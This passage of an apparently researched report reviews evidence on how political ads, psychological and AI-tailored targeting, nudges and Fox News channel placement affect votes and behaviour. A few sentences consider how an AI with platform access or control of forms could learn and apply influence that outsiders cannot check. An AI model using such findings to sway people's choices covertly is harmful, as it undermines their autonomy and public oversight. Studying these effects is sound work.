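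That is fairly weak evidence. The researchers had planned to compare people by party registration, but this was missing for 72% of the sample. They switched to modeled support for Trump after seeing the early voting data but before seeing final turnout. The difference was largest in early voting, at 1.0 point in Biden's favor, and in-person voting showed a 0.3-point difference in Trump's favor. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced the original estimates. Using a machine-learning method called a causal forest, they also found a larger and statistically significant average effect, which they attribute to the method and not to a flaw in the original.

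Even taken at face value, the 0.7-point difference amounts to few votes. The two groups of leaners contained about 1.04 million people. If Acronym had advertised to all of them, the estimates imply that about 2,100 more Biden leaners and 1,500 fewer Trump leaners would have voted. Suppose that a Trump support score of 35 out of 100, typical of the Biden leaners, means a 35% chance of preferring Trump. Each extra Biden leaner who votes then adds 0.3 votes to Biden's lead on average (0.65 minus 0.35), and each Trump leaner who stays home adds about the same. In total, Biden's lead would grow by about 1,100 votes, or 0.1% of the number of people in the two groups. This excludes any votes the ads gained by changing people's minds.

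### Taking political ads away

Another experiment during the same election removed ads instead of adding them. For the last six weeks of the campaign, Meta replaced all political ads in some users' feeds with other ads. For another group of Facebook users, it removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, including the control groups.

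Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week. By one estimate, Americans saw 8.4 a week on television before earlier presidential elections. Removing the ads had no statistically significant effect on any of the nine main outcomes after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They can rule out effects above 0.043 standard deviations on political knowledge, polarization, participation and the perceived legitimacy of the election, and above 0.024 on opinions of Trump.

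The limits on turnout are looser. Allcott and colleagues rule out effects on self-reported turnout above about 0.7 percentage points. (The article prints "0.0069 percentage points", but it codes turnout as 0 or 1, so 0.0069 must mean 0.69 points.) Based on official records for Facebook users who favored one of the two parties, the ads could have lowered turnout by as much as 3.2 points or raised it by as much as 1.3.

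The ads may have had little effect because most were not meant to change anyone's mind. Of the presidential ads that the Facebook control group saw, 46% asked for donations and 26% were meant to persuade. Campaigns mostly showed their ads to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had already decided. The experiment therefore tested the ads that campaigns chose to buy, which may not be the ads that would have moved the most votes.

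This habit of advertising to supporters made it possible to estimate what each party got for its money. Removing ads from a Democrat's feed is roughly the same as removing only Democratic ads, and likewise for Republicans. Allcott and colleagues estimate that seeing the ads gained a user's own party 2.0 net votes per 100 people (a switch between candidates counts as two), with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.2. The parties spent about $1.39 per person on these ads, after subtracting the other side's ads to the same people, so the upper limit is

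0.042 ÷ $1.39 ≈ 0.030 net votes per dollar

or 30 net votes per $1,000.

For a campaign, 30 votes per $1,000 would be an excellent return. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate of about 6 for television, so Facebook ads could have been five times as cost-effective as television without the experiment detecting it. The limit also depends on which ads count as presidential, and it rises to 77 under a narrower definition. The result is much more informative about the ads' overall effect on the country than about their return per dollar, because campaigns spent little per person and each party's gains partly canceled the other's.

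### Undisclosed ads in 2016

A study of an earlier election appears to contradict these results. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) examined Facebook ads from groups that had not reported their campaigning to the US authorities. One was the Internet Research Agency, a Russian operation that told Black Americans not to vote. About 13,500 people installed a tool that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, and the researchers matched these people to voting records.

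Turnout was 65.9% among people who saw what Kim and colleagues classify as voter suppression ads and 67.8% among comparable people who did not, a gap of 1.86 percentage points. The category includes calls to boycott the election and false information about voting, but also ads for third-party candidates and attacks on a candidate from the viewer's own side.

Nobody assigned these ads at random, so the researchers built a comparison group using entropy balancing, a method that reweights the unexposed people until they match the exposed people on average. They matched the groups on 35 traits, including race, income, party and past voting. If those traits cover everything that affects both who sees the ads and who votes, the remaining gap in turnout is the effect of the ads.

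Kim and colleagues argue that exposure is free of self-selection because advertisers choose who sees their ads. But an advertiser who wants to discourage voting has reason to target people who already doubt that voting is worthwhile, and Facebook then shows the ad to those it expects to respond. If the 35 traits don't fully account for that doubt, the exposed group would have voted less even without the ads.

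Kim and colleagues' own checks gave mixed results. Exposure in 2016 did not predict lower turnout in 2012, as it might have if the ads had simply gone to habitual nonvoters. But when the researchers compared exposed people only with those who saw other political ads, or only with those who saw no political ads, the differences in turnout were not statistically significant, perhaps partly because the comparison groups were smaller. The researchers urge caution about cause and effect.

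Kim and colleagues' largest estimate is a 17.3-point drop in turnout among nonwhite voters in mostly nonwhite counties of battleground states. *Big if true* (Gelman, Bullock and Sood, 2026), a critique of research that portrays voters as easily manipulated, reports that efforts to raise turnout usually have an effect of zero to four points. No known technique consistently does better. Discouraging people from voting could be easier than mobilizing them, but a 17-point effect from a few weeks of Facebook ads would be extraordinary. Kim and colleagues also note that their estimates for some of these small groups are imprecise.

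They also say the average gap "amounts to approximately 4.7 million fewer votes nationally". That is 1.86% of about 250 million people, roughly the voting-age population in 2016. But the gap applies only to people who saw the ads, so the real loss would be 4.7 million multiplied by the share of that population who saw them.

The study is much stronger on who received the ads, because it recorded the ads directly. Nonwhite voters in mostly nonwhite counties of battleground states saw more of them than others did, even after adjusting for income, education and party. An observational study can establish this pattern and show that exposure came before the vote, but not how the same people would have behaved without seeing the ads.

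### Matching ads to personality

The suppression ads were targeted mainly by race and place. Psychological targeting goes further by adapting a message to the viewer's personality. The best-known test is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which used Facebook ads that reached more than 3.5 million people. It reports up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases when ads matched people's personalities.

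Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so Matz and colleagues targeted them by the pages they had liked. Earlier research had found which likes were typical of extraverts and which of introverts. For a beauty retailer, they wrote one ad for each type and showed both ads to both audiences. The extraverts' ad said "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and the introverts' ad said "Beauty doesn't have to shout".

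The retailer's ads reached about 3.1 million women and produced 10,346 clicks and 390 purchases, or about 1 click per 300 women and 1 purchase per 8,000. Women were about 54% more likely to buy when the ad matched their personality, but not significantly more likely to click. If the matched and mismatched groups were about the same size, there were roughly 15 purchases per 100,000 women in the matched group and 10 per 100,000 in the mismatched group.

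The 40% figure comes from an experiment that matched ads for a crossword app to how open people were to new experiences. The ads reached 84,176 people, of whom 1,130 clicked and 500 installed the app. At that rate, a 38% increase in clicks means about 4 more clicks per 1,000 people. Gains like these can be profitable for a company that advertises to millions, but nearly everyone ignored the ad whether or not it matched their personality.

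Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson argued in 2018 that the gains might come from differences in who saw each ad rather than from matching ads to personality. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a broad audience, and the platform's delivery system then shows the ad mainly to the people in that audience it predicts will click or buy. Matz and colleagues ran each ad as a separate campaign without randomly assigning people to ads, so two ads aimed at the same audience could have reached different people.

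Suppose, for example, that an audience consists of keen shoppers, 2% of whom click on any beauty ad, and casual shoppers, 0.5% of whom do. Two ads are equally good, but the delivery system shows the first to a group that is 60% keen shoppers and the second to a group that is 40% keen shoppers. The first gets a click rate of 1.4% and the second 1.1%, so the first appears 27% more effective.

In *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and colleagues agree that delivery algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies but think the algorithms are unlikely to explain these results. Each ad did better with the audience it was written for, which gives them some support. If the system had sent one ad to keener shoppers in both audiences, that ad would have done better with both. But the system could also have found the likeliest buyers for each pairing of ad and audience, and only random assignment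 could rule that out.

Platforms' tools for comparing ads do not necessarily solve the problem. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that even when a platform randomizes which ad a person is eligible to see, its algorithm can deliver each ad to a different mix of people. This matters less to an advertiser who only wants sales, since the same system will choose the audience in future campaigns. But it means the comparison may not show whether the tailored ads persuaded people or the algorithm showed them to people who were already ready to buy. Matz and colleagues also had no group that saw no ad, so they could not tell how many of the 390 buyers would have bought something anyway.

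### Cambridge Analytica

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica made far larger claims for psychological targeting. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed in 2016 that the firm could win voters over by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical Psychological Science's "Nuclear Bomb" Moment?* (2021) recounts press reports that the firm had built psychological profiles of 230 million Americans.

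Investigators found that the company had misused personal data, but nobody has shown that its profiles changed an election. It had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz that only a few hundred thousand of them had taken. Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, reported in 2020 that the company had mostly used widely available methods and that its own staff had doubted some of its public claims. She also found that it had not worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early inquiries, although the 2024 article lists the Vote Leave campaign among its clients.

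### What targeting adds to a good message

How effective targeting looks depends on what researchers compare it with. Suppose that message A raises support by 4 points among introverts and 2 among extraverts, while message B raises it by 1 and 3. With equal numbers of each type, sending each person the message that works better for their type raises support by an average of 3.5 points. Sending each person the other message raises it by 1.5, so matching looks more than twice as effective as mismatching. But a campaign with no personality data could gain 3 points by sending message A to everybody, so targeting adds only half a point.

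Ben Tappin and colleagues used this stricter comparison in a 2023 study of American policy ads. They first tested many ads on a sample of people, then used machine learning to predict which ad would work best for whom. In survey experiments, the targeted ads persuaded people at least 70% more, on average, than either the single best ad or an ad chosen at random. If the single best ad moves support by 1 point, a 70% gain means the targeted ads move it by 1.7 points.

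The advantage appeared mainly on one of two policy issues, and it was more limited when Tappin and colleagues used targeting to choose which issue to raise with each person. They found no benefit from using more than one personal characteristic to choose the ad, so a detailed psychological profile would have added little to knowing one useful fact about a person, such as their party.

Language models let campaigns write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a fixed set. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested this in 2024 by giving GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and asking it to write messages for them on four political issues. Among 8,587 participants, the tailored messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no sign that the personal details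 helped.

Studies of personality targeting have been more favorable to targeting. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total and found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to a psychological trait were more influential than untailored ones. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found across three studies that people judged political ads matched to their personality more persuasive than other ads. A popup warning that an ad was targeted did not remove the difference.

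These findings conflict less with the null result from GPT-4 than they seem to. In the studies by Carrella and colleagues, people rated how persuasive an ad was, and someone can find an ad well made without changing their mind. Hackenburg and Margetts measured support for the policy itself. They also gave the model demographic and political facts, not personality scores, and personality may be more useful. But nobody has shown in a field experiment that matching political ads to personality changes votes.

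Between 73% and 90% of the presidential ads on Facebook, depending on the definition, were targeted with campaigns' own data. In the Meta experiment, conducted during a real campaign, removing only the targeted ads had no reliable effect on turnout or attitudes. It was associated with slightly more votes for Trump, but Allcott and colleagues think this was probably chance, because removing all political ads had no such effect. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) studied live exchanges, where personalization may work differently because a chatbot can respond to what the person says.

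### Why the effects of ads are so hard to measure

Companies have the same difficulty with ordinary ads, even though they can observe sales directly. In 2015, Randall Lewis and Justin Rao analyzed 25 large advertising experiments by American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of people. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical company could not tell a campaign that lost half the money spent on it from one that earned a 50% profit.

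Ads are cheap, and purchases vary enormously from person to person. In an example based on typical figures from Lewis and Rao, an ad campaign costs $0.14 per person, and half of every dollar of sales is profit. The campaign breaks even if it raises sales by $0.28 per person and earns a 25% return if it raises them by $0.35. Average sales are about $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

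By the same rule of thumb as for the 2020 feed experiments, the standard error must be no larger than the effect divided by 2.8. With two groups of n people each, the standard error is the standard deviation multiplied by √(2/n). To detect that the campaign had any effect at all, when the true effect is $0.35, the company needs

n = 2 × (75 × 2.8 ÷ 0.35)² = 720,000

people in each group. To distinguish a 25% return from breaking even, it must detect a difference of only $0.07. This is a fifth as large, so it takes 25 times as many people, or 18 million in each group.

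Votes vary less than sales, but small margins can decide elections. By the same rule, the Acronym experiment, even with two million participants, could reliably detect an average effect on turnout only if it was at least about 0.34 percentage points. Biden won Arizona, one of the experiment's five states, by 0.3 points. An experiment with equal groups would need nearly 8 million people to detect an effect of 0.1 points on turnout, though adjusting for past voting would reduce that somewhat.

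Comparing people who happened to see an ad with similar people who did not is often an inaccurate substitute for such large experiments. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) took 15 randomized ad experiments on Facebook, with about 500 million observations, and set aside the random control groups. They then tried to recover the true effects with standard observational methods, using detailed data on people's characteristics and behavior. In half of the experiments, these methods misjudged the percentage increase in purchases by a factor of about three.

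Those methods assume, as does the comparison of people who did and did not see suppression ads in 2016, that the measured traits capture everything relevant. Gordon and colleagues had far more people and much of Facebook's own data, and still could not reliably separate the effect of an ad from the reasons someone saw it. An outside researcher who finds a two-point gap in turnout has even less data for separating the two.

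A company that owns a platform can randomize ads across hundreds of millions of users. An AI with the same access could learn which messages work, and people outside the company would have no comparable way to check.

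## Nudges in journals and in government trials

A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without removing any option or appreciably changing its price. Examples include a simpler letter, a deadline reminder, and a line telling people that most of their neighbors have already paid. An AI that writes or arranges what people see could send millions of these. Nudges are unusually well documented because two American government teams kept the results of every trial they ran, including the failures. Their nudges raised the intended behavior by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in similar trials published in academic journals.

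### Informing, reminding and setting the default

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge" in 2008, and researchers now apply it to techniques that work in quite different ways. Some nudges give people information, such as how their energy use compares with their neighbors'. Others remind people or help them plan. A default changes what happens to people who do nothing, as when a company enrolls new employees in its retirement plan unless they opt out.

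Defaults can have very large effects. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 that at one American company, 86% of employees hired under automatic enrollment took part in the retirement plan, compared with 49% of those hired shortly before, who had to sign up. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the average effect of defaults at 0.58 standard deviations and of highlighting information at 0.27. The estimate for defaults comes from only 14 results, and its confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 1.00.

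Defaults raise savings less over the long run than enrollment figures suggest. James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues followed nine retirement plans in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024). Employees often changed jobs and withdrew their savings when they left, and many opted out of automatic contribution increases. Automatic enrollment raised long-run saving by about 0.6% of income, and the automatic increases added about 0.3%.

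An information-only AI can inform and remind people, but it usually can't set a default, because it doesn't run the retirement plan or the voter register. The exception is on its own service, as when X made its algorithmic feed the default, but such a default determines only what people see.

### Every trial from two government teams

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected the records of two "nudge units", teams that apply behavioral research to public services. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with federal agencies, and the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office worked mainly with cities. In a typical trial, some members of the military received the usual email about re-enrolling in a savings plan, while others received a shorter, personalized one with clear steps.

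The researchers excluded trials that used payments or defaults and trials without a yes-or-no outcome. That left 126 randomized trials, of which only 16 had led to academic papers. For comparison, they took 26 journal trials from two earlier reviews and applied the same exclusions.

| | Academic journals | Government teams |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| People | 505,337 | 23.5 million |
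| Rate of the behavior without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average effect (points) | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Median effect (points) | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |

Half of the government nudges changed behavior by 0.5 percentage points or less, and a few large successes pulled up the average. Reminders to pay a sewer bill were among the most effective. A redesigned website meant to attract applicants to a city board had a negative effect. Facebook's 2010 election-day message, at 0.39 points, was slightly less effective than the median government nudge.

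Physical letters raised the intended behavior by an average of 2.4 points and emails by 1.1, while the seven nudges on websites had an average effect of about zero. Messages about what other people do raised the behavior by an average of 0.9 points, and nudges that redesigned the choice itself, for example by prompting people to make an active decision, raised it by 7.0. DellaVigna and Linos caution against treating these differences as causal, since the teams chose different techniques for different problems. But the pattern suggests that an AI that controls the form people fill in has more influence than one that only sends them messages.

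### How selective publication inflates an average

Publication bias can produce a large average from small effects, even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a reminder truly raises vaccination from 20% to 21%, and 1,000 teams each test it on 800 people who get the reminder and 800 who do not. The standard error of each estimate is about 2 points, so a team needs an estimate above 3.92 points (1.96 × 2) for a statistically significant increase. About 72 teams will get one by luck, and their estimates will average 4.8 points. If all 72 publish, along with a tenth of the other 928, whose estimates average 0.7, then the published average is

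(72 × 4.8 + 93 × 0.7) ÷ 165 ≈ 2.5 points

That is two and a half times the true effect. With 80,000 people in each group, the standard error would fall to 0.2 points. Nearly every team would then get a significant result, and the published average would be very close to 1 point.

The journal trials show signs of this kind of selection. Many papers test several nudges, and one success may be enough for publication, so DellaVigna and Linos looked at the most significant result in each trial. That result passed the threshold of 1.96 standard errors by less than one standard error in nine papers, but missed it by less than one in only two. They estimate that trials without any significant result were a tenth as likely to be published as trials with one. The estimate covers both studies that researchers never wrote up and studies that editors rejected. The government records show no such gap.

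Correcting for selective publication lowers the journal average from 8.7 to 3.9 points, which accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between journal and government trials. When the model also includes the kinds of nudges each group tested, publication bias accounts for 77% of the difference and differences in the nudges for about 20%. More of the journal trials approached people in person or dealt with environmental choices, and both kinds of trial tended to have larger effects. Academic involvement does not seem to explain the difference, because government trials with university faculty averaged only 1.0 points. These shares are rough, since the corrected average of 3.9 has a standard error of 1.9.

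Low statistical power, meaning samples too small to detect modest effects reliably, has no separate share of the gap. DellaVigna and Linos ran simulations to show why:

| Average effect in points | With selective publication | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Journal nudges, small samples | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Journal nudges, large samples | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Government nudges, small samples | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Government nudges, large samples | 2.4 | 1.4 |

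Small samples make individual results noisier, but they raise the average only if the disappointing results go missing.

Academics may have accepted small samples because they expected large effects. When DellaVigna and Linos asked 66 academic researchers to predict the average effect in the government trials, the median answer was 4.0 points. The median among 28 people who worked in nudge units was 1.95, much closer to the actual average.

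Selective publication could also favor nudges that really are better. The government teams did not repeat the journal experiments, so DellaVigna and Linos cannot tell how many of the published successes came from good ideas and how many from luck. They consider 1.4 points a likely lower bound on what behavioral science can achieve, because officials often limited what the teams could try and because an agency that tests several nudges can keep the best one.

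### The dispute over the average nudge

The same year, Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 estimates from 212 publications, this time including defaults, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They found moderate publication bias but based their main conclusion on the uncorrected average.

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalyzed the data by combining many statistical models, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. Some models estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published. Imprecise studies tend to report larger effects, so other models extrapolate from that trend to what a perfectly precise study would find. The average effect fell to 0.04.

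| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise result per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The data on information nudges were about 34 times more likely if the true average effect was zero than if it was not. The evidence was inconclusive for structural nudges and for all nudges together. Maier and colleagues later explained in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that "no evidence" in their title therefore does not mean evidence that nudges fail. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They name defaults as one of the few exceptions to the claim in their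 title.

Behavioral Scientist's *Making Sense of the “Do Nudges Work?” Debate* replies that the government trials show real effects with publication bias removed. This is true, but those effects are about the same size as the corrected average from Maier and colleagues, which is 0.04 standard deviations. An outcome that 17.3% of people choose has a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points, so the trials' average rise of 1.4 points is also about 0.04 standard deviations. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two studies covered different nudges, and a conversion based on each trial's odds gives about 0.15. An average effect this small can still be worth having when an email costs nothing to send.

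Another reply, from the research-methods blog Data Colada, is that averaging such different interventions is meaningless, with or without a correction. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022) extends the objection to the 8.7 points for academic journals. The largest effect in the data Mertens and colleagues used, for example, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when it served bigger portions. That effect was 3.08 standard deviations, partly because everyone who finished the dish got the same score, which made the standard deviation unusually small. The effect on calories in the whole meal was about 0.80, and neither figure helps estimate the effect of reminder emails.

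An average near zero can also hide nudges that work. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction models assume a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution of true effects. If that distribution is centered near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. The models therefore imply that a great many negative results went unpublished. But the same data could arise if few nudges backfire, most do almost nothing and a minority work well.

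Replication Index calculates that nudges with positive true effects have an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations in the model Maier and colleagues used, and 0.44 in one of those Szaszi and colleagues used. These figures are less encouraging than they look, because averaging only positive effects always gives a positive number, and someone choosing a nudge doesn't know in advance whether its effect will be positive.

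The government trials are better evidence than the journal studies that a minority of nudges work well, because they include the failures. DellaVigna and Linos found that a single bell curve fit the trial results poorly and a mixture of two fit much better. In the mixture, 78% of trials came from a group with an average effect of 0.35 percentage points, and the rest came from a group with an average effect of 5.1. An organization that could identify the second group beforehand would get several times the average effect.

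### Testing many nudges at once

Large trials that test many nudges on the same population suggest that experts are not good at predicting which will work best. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programs on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programs significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, but only 8% had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. Outside judges failed to predict which programs would do best. The most successful one offered small rewards for returning after a missed workout, so it was part nudge and part payment.

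A later trial came closer to what an information-only AI could do. Milkman and colleagues (2022) tested 22 text-message reminders about flu vaccination on 689,693 customers of Walmart's pharmacies. The messages raised the vaccination rate by an average of 2.0 percentage points, from about 29%. In the most effective version, people read that a vaccine was "waiting for you" and got the reminder again three days later. Neither experts nor laypeople had predicted that this version would work best.

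If judgment is a poor guide, whoever can run the most tests, such as a large platform, has the advantage. They still have to guard against a small version of publication bias. The best of 22 results is probably partly due to luck, so its measured effect will tend to shrink in a second trial.

### Syntheses from 2025 and 2026

Newer reviews cover far more studies but have not settled how large the average effect of nudges is. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomized trials on health, finance and sustainability. The average effect was 0.173 standard deviations before correction for publication bias and 0.063 after it. The trials also included financial incentives and efforts to build people's skills, so the average for nudges alone could be different.

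Another 2025 synthesis, by Hu and colleagues, covered only nudges. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that it pooled 14 meta-analyses with about 30 million participants and found an average effect of 0.27. One method of correcting for publication bias gave 0.29, while another, which adjusts for the larger effects in small studies, gave 0.004. Structural nudges averaged 0.40 and information nudges 0.23, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

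The choice of correction matters just as much for climate-related behavior. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalyzed 144 estimates from 91 studies of efforts such as energy-saving advice. The benefit was 0.093 standard deviations before correction and zero after it. But when they left out the models that adjust for larger effects in small studies, the estimate was 0.064, and the data no longer favored either an effect or no effect.

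Such adjustments can go too far, because the larger effects in small studies may be real. A researcher who talks to 50 people in person may influence them more than one who emails 50,000. For an information-only AI, though, the large, impersonal studies are more relevant. In the climate data, studies with at least 500 people per group found an average benefit of 0.028 before correction. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect that small takes at least 40,100 people, and only 8 of the 17 estimates from these studies had that many.

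Messages about what other people do are especially easy for a feed or chatbot to produce. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* combined 89 studies of such messages about health. It found a small benefit, but after correction the benefit disappeared and there was moderate evidence that the true average effect is zero.

When a nudge works, the effect can outlast it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research on home energy reports, which compare a household's energy use with its neighbors'. After the reports stopped, their effect faded by only 10% to 20% a year. These households had received reports repeatedly, so the finding is weak evidence about the effect of a single message.

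Nudges do not seem to need secrecy to work. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) found that being open about a nudge had a positive effect on behavior. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites a review that found that disclosure makes little difference to whether people follow a nudge. Whether they already wanted the option it favors matters more. Similarly, the chatbots that asked people to sign petitions mainly got signatures from those who already agreed. A reminder to vote may therefore help someone who already meant to vote, but it is unlikely to win over someone who prefers the other candidate.

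## A television channel's place in the cable lineup

Experiments on feeds, ads and nudges usually last weeks or months, but people can watch the same television channel for years. Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, reached towns in different years, and its channel number varied by area. Economists have used both facts to estimate its effect on votes. In the 2000 presidential election, its arrival in a town raised the Republican share of the vote by roughly half a percentage point. In 2008, a lower channel number, which led people to watch slightly more, raised the Republican share by a few tenths of a point.

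These are natural experiments, in which something other than a researcher determines almost at random who gets a treatment. They can cover whole towns over many years, but they require assumptions that a randomized experiment does not.

### The arrival of Fox News

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996. Most towns had a single cable company with limited channel space, and the companies reached agreements with Fox at different times. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband offered the channel in 32.5% of the towns it served, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in only 7.5%. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared election results from 9,256 towns in 28 states, about a fifth of which had the channel by 2000.

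DellaVigna and Kaplan found that between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 points more in towns with Fox than in towns without it, after they adjusted for differences between the towns and compared those in the same congressional district. Among towns in the same county, the difference was 0.7 points. Without these adjustments, the share rose by less in towns with Fox (5.9 points) than in towns without it (7.1 points), but the towns with Fox were larger and more urban, and their cable systems had more channels.

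This method assumes that, among similar neighboring towns, chance determined which ones had Fox. Two checks support the assumption. After the adjustments, towns with Fox in 2000 had not been more Republican in 1996 than towns without it, and they had not been moving toward the Republicans before the channel existed.

The result depends on how researchers handle the data. An earlier draft of the study found no effect, mainly because it gave small and large towns equal weight and included towns with unreliable records. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) later found that nearly 40% of the places the study had counted as lacking Fox on cable actually had it. Using more accurate data, it estimated the effect at 0.26 to 0.36 points.

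DellaVigna and Kaplan originally estimated that Fox moved about 200,000 votes from Al Gore to George W. Bush nationwide. About 10,800 of these would have been in Florida, which Bush won by 537 votes. The channel also raised the Republican vote share in Senate races by 0.7 percentage points, although it barely covered most of the candidates. This suggests it shifted viewers' general politics and not just their opinion of Bush.

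The persuasion rate is much less certain than the effect on votes, because it depends on who counts as a viewer. In the comparison within counties, having Fox on cable raised the share of people who watched it for at least half an hour a week by 2.5 percentage points. If Fox changed only these people's votes, it persuaded about 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. Counting everyone who recalled watching at all in the past week makes the audience more than three times as large and lowers the rate to 8%. The comparison within congressional districts gives rates of 12% and 3%.

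### From channel number to votes

By the mid-2000s almost every cable system carried Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number instead. The most popular channels usually have low numbers, and people looking for something else to watch tend to start there, so they are more likely to come across Fox on channel 25 than on channel 65.

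When Fox launched, cable companies were upgrading their equipment and adding many new channels, and they often gave each one the next free number. Fox's number in an area therefore depended on when the local company upgraded and signed its contracts, and had little to do with local politics. Companies rarely changed the numbers later, so the timing of an upgrade or contract in the 1990s could affect viewing for a decade.

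Martin and Yurukoglu first measured how the number affected viewing. Between 2005 and 2008, each place further up the lineup cost Fox 0.174 minutes of viewing per household per week. A difference of about 14 places, which is one standard deviation, therefore cost it 2.5 minutes. They then measured how the number affected votes, and found that each place further up cost John McCain, the Republican candidate in 2008, 0.027 points. If the number influenced votes only by changing how much people watched Fox, then dividing one by the other gives the effect of viewing:

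0.027 ÷ 0.174 ≈ 0.155 points per weekly minute

Economists call this method instrumental variables. After further adjusting for local tastes, the estimate was 0.12 points per minute, or 0.3 points for 2.5 minutes (95% confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.6). When Martin and Yurukoglu compared only areas within the same county, they got a similar estimate, but the interval included zero.

The 2.5 minutes is an average over all households, so it could come from a few people who watched much more. Because the channel numbers were so stable, these people had probably been watching more for years. The effect of 0.3 points therefore does not mean that a clip of two and a half minutes changes people's votes.

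Martin and Yurukoglu tested whether Fox News had lower channel numbers in places that already favored it. Areas where it had a low number had not voted more Republican in 1996 or given a larger share of their donations to Republicans. Satellite subscribers provide a better test because they live in the same areas but see a national lineup. The channel's number on local cable had no detectable relationship with how much Fox News they watched.

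The calculation also assumes that Fox's channel number affects votes only through Fox viewing, which is harder to check. For example, if cable systems that gave Fox a low number tended to give CNN a high one, some of the effect could come from people watching less CNN. Martin and Yurukoglu's main equations adjust for the channel number of MSNBC, a rival news channel, but not for CNN's.

The claim that order affects votes does not need this last assumption, because it holds whichever channel people watched more or less. Moving Fox 14 places down the lineup raised McCain's share by about 0.4 points, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. This is direct evidence that the order of options can change real votes, which the experiments with mock search engines could not provide. The effect on attention was much weaker than in search. Moving Fox 14 places changed its average viewing time,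 around an hour a week, by only about 4%, while moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by over 40%.

### What the channel was worth in three elections

To estimate Fox's total effect, Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which people choose channels partly by their politics and then move toward the politics of what they watch. For someone who watches one channel for T hours a week, the position on a left-right scale after a year is

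new position = (old position + 0.052 × T × channel's position) ÷ (1 + 0.052 × T)

A centrist at 0 who watches a channel at 10 for one hour a week moves to about 0.5, and one who watches for ten hours a week moves to about 3.4. People who have moved toward a channel become more likely to watch it, which moves them further.

The model gives estimates for each election, in percentage points of the presidential vote:

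| Election | Republican share lost if Fox News were not on cable | Largest swing Fox News could cause | Largest swing one owner of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 2004 | 3.59 | 9.6 | 21.2 |
| 2008 | 6.34 | 15.7 | 28.9 |

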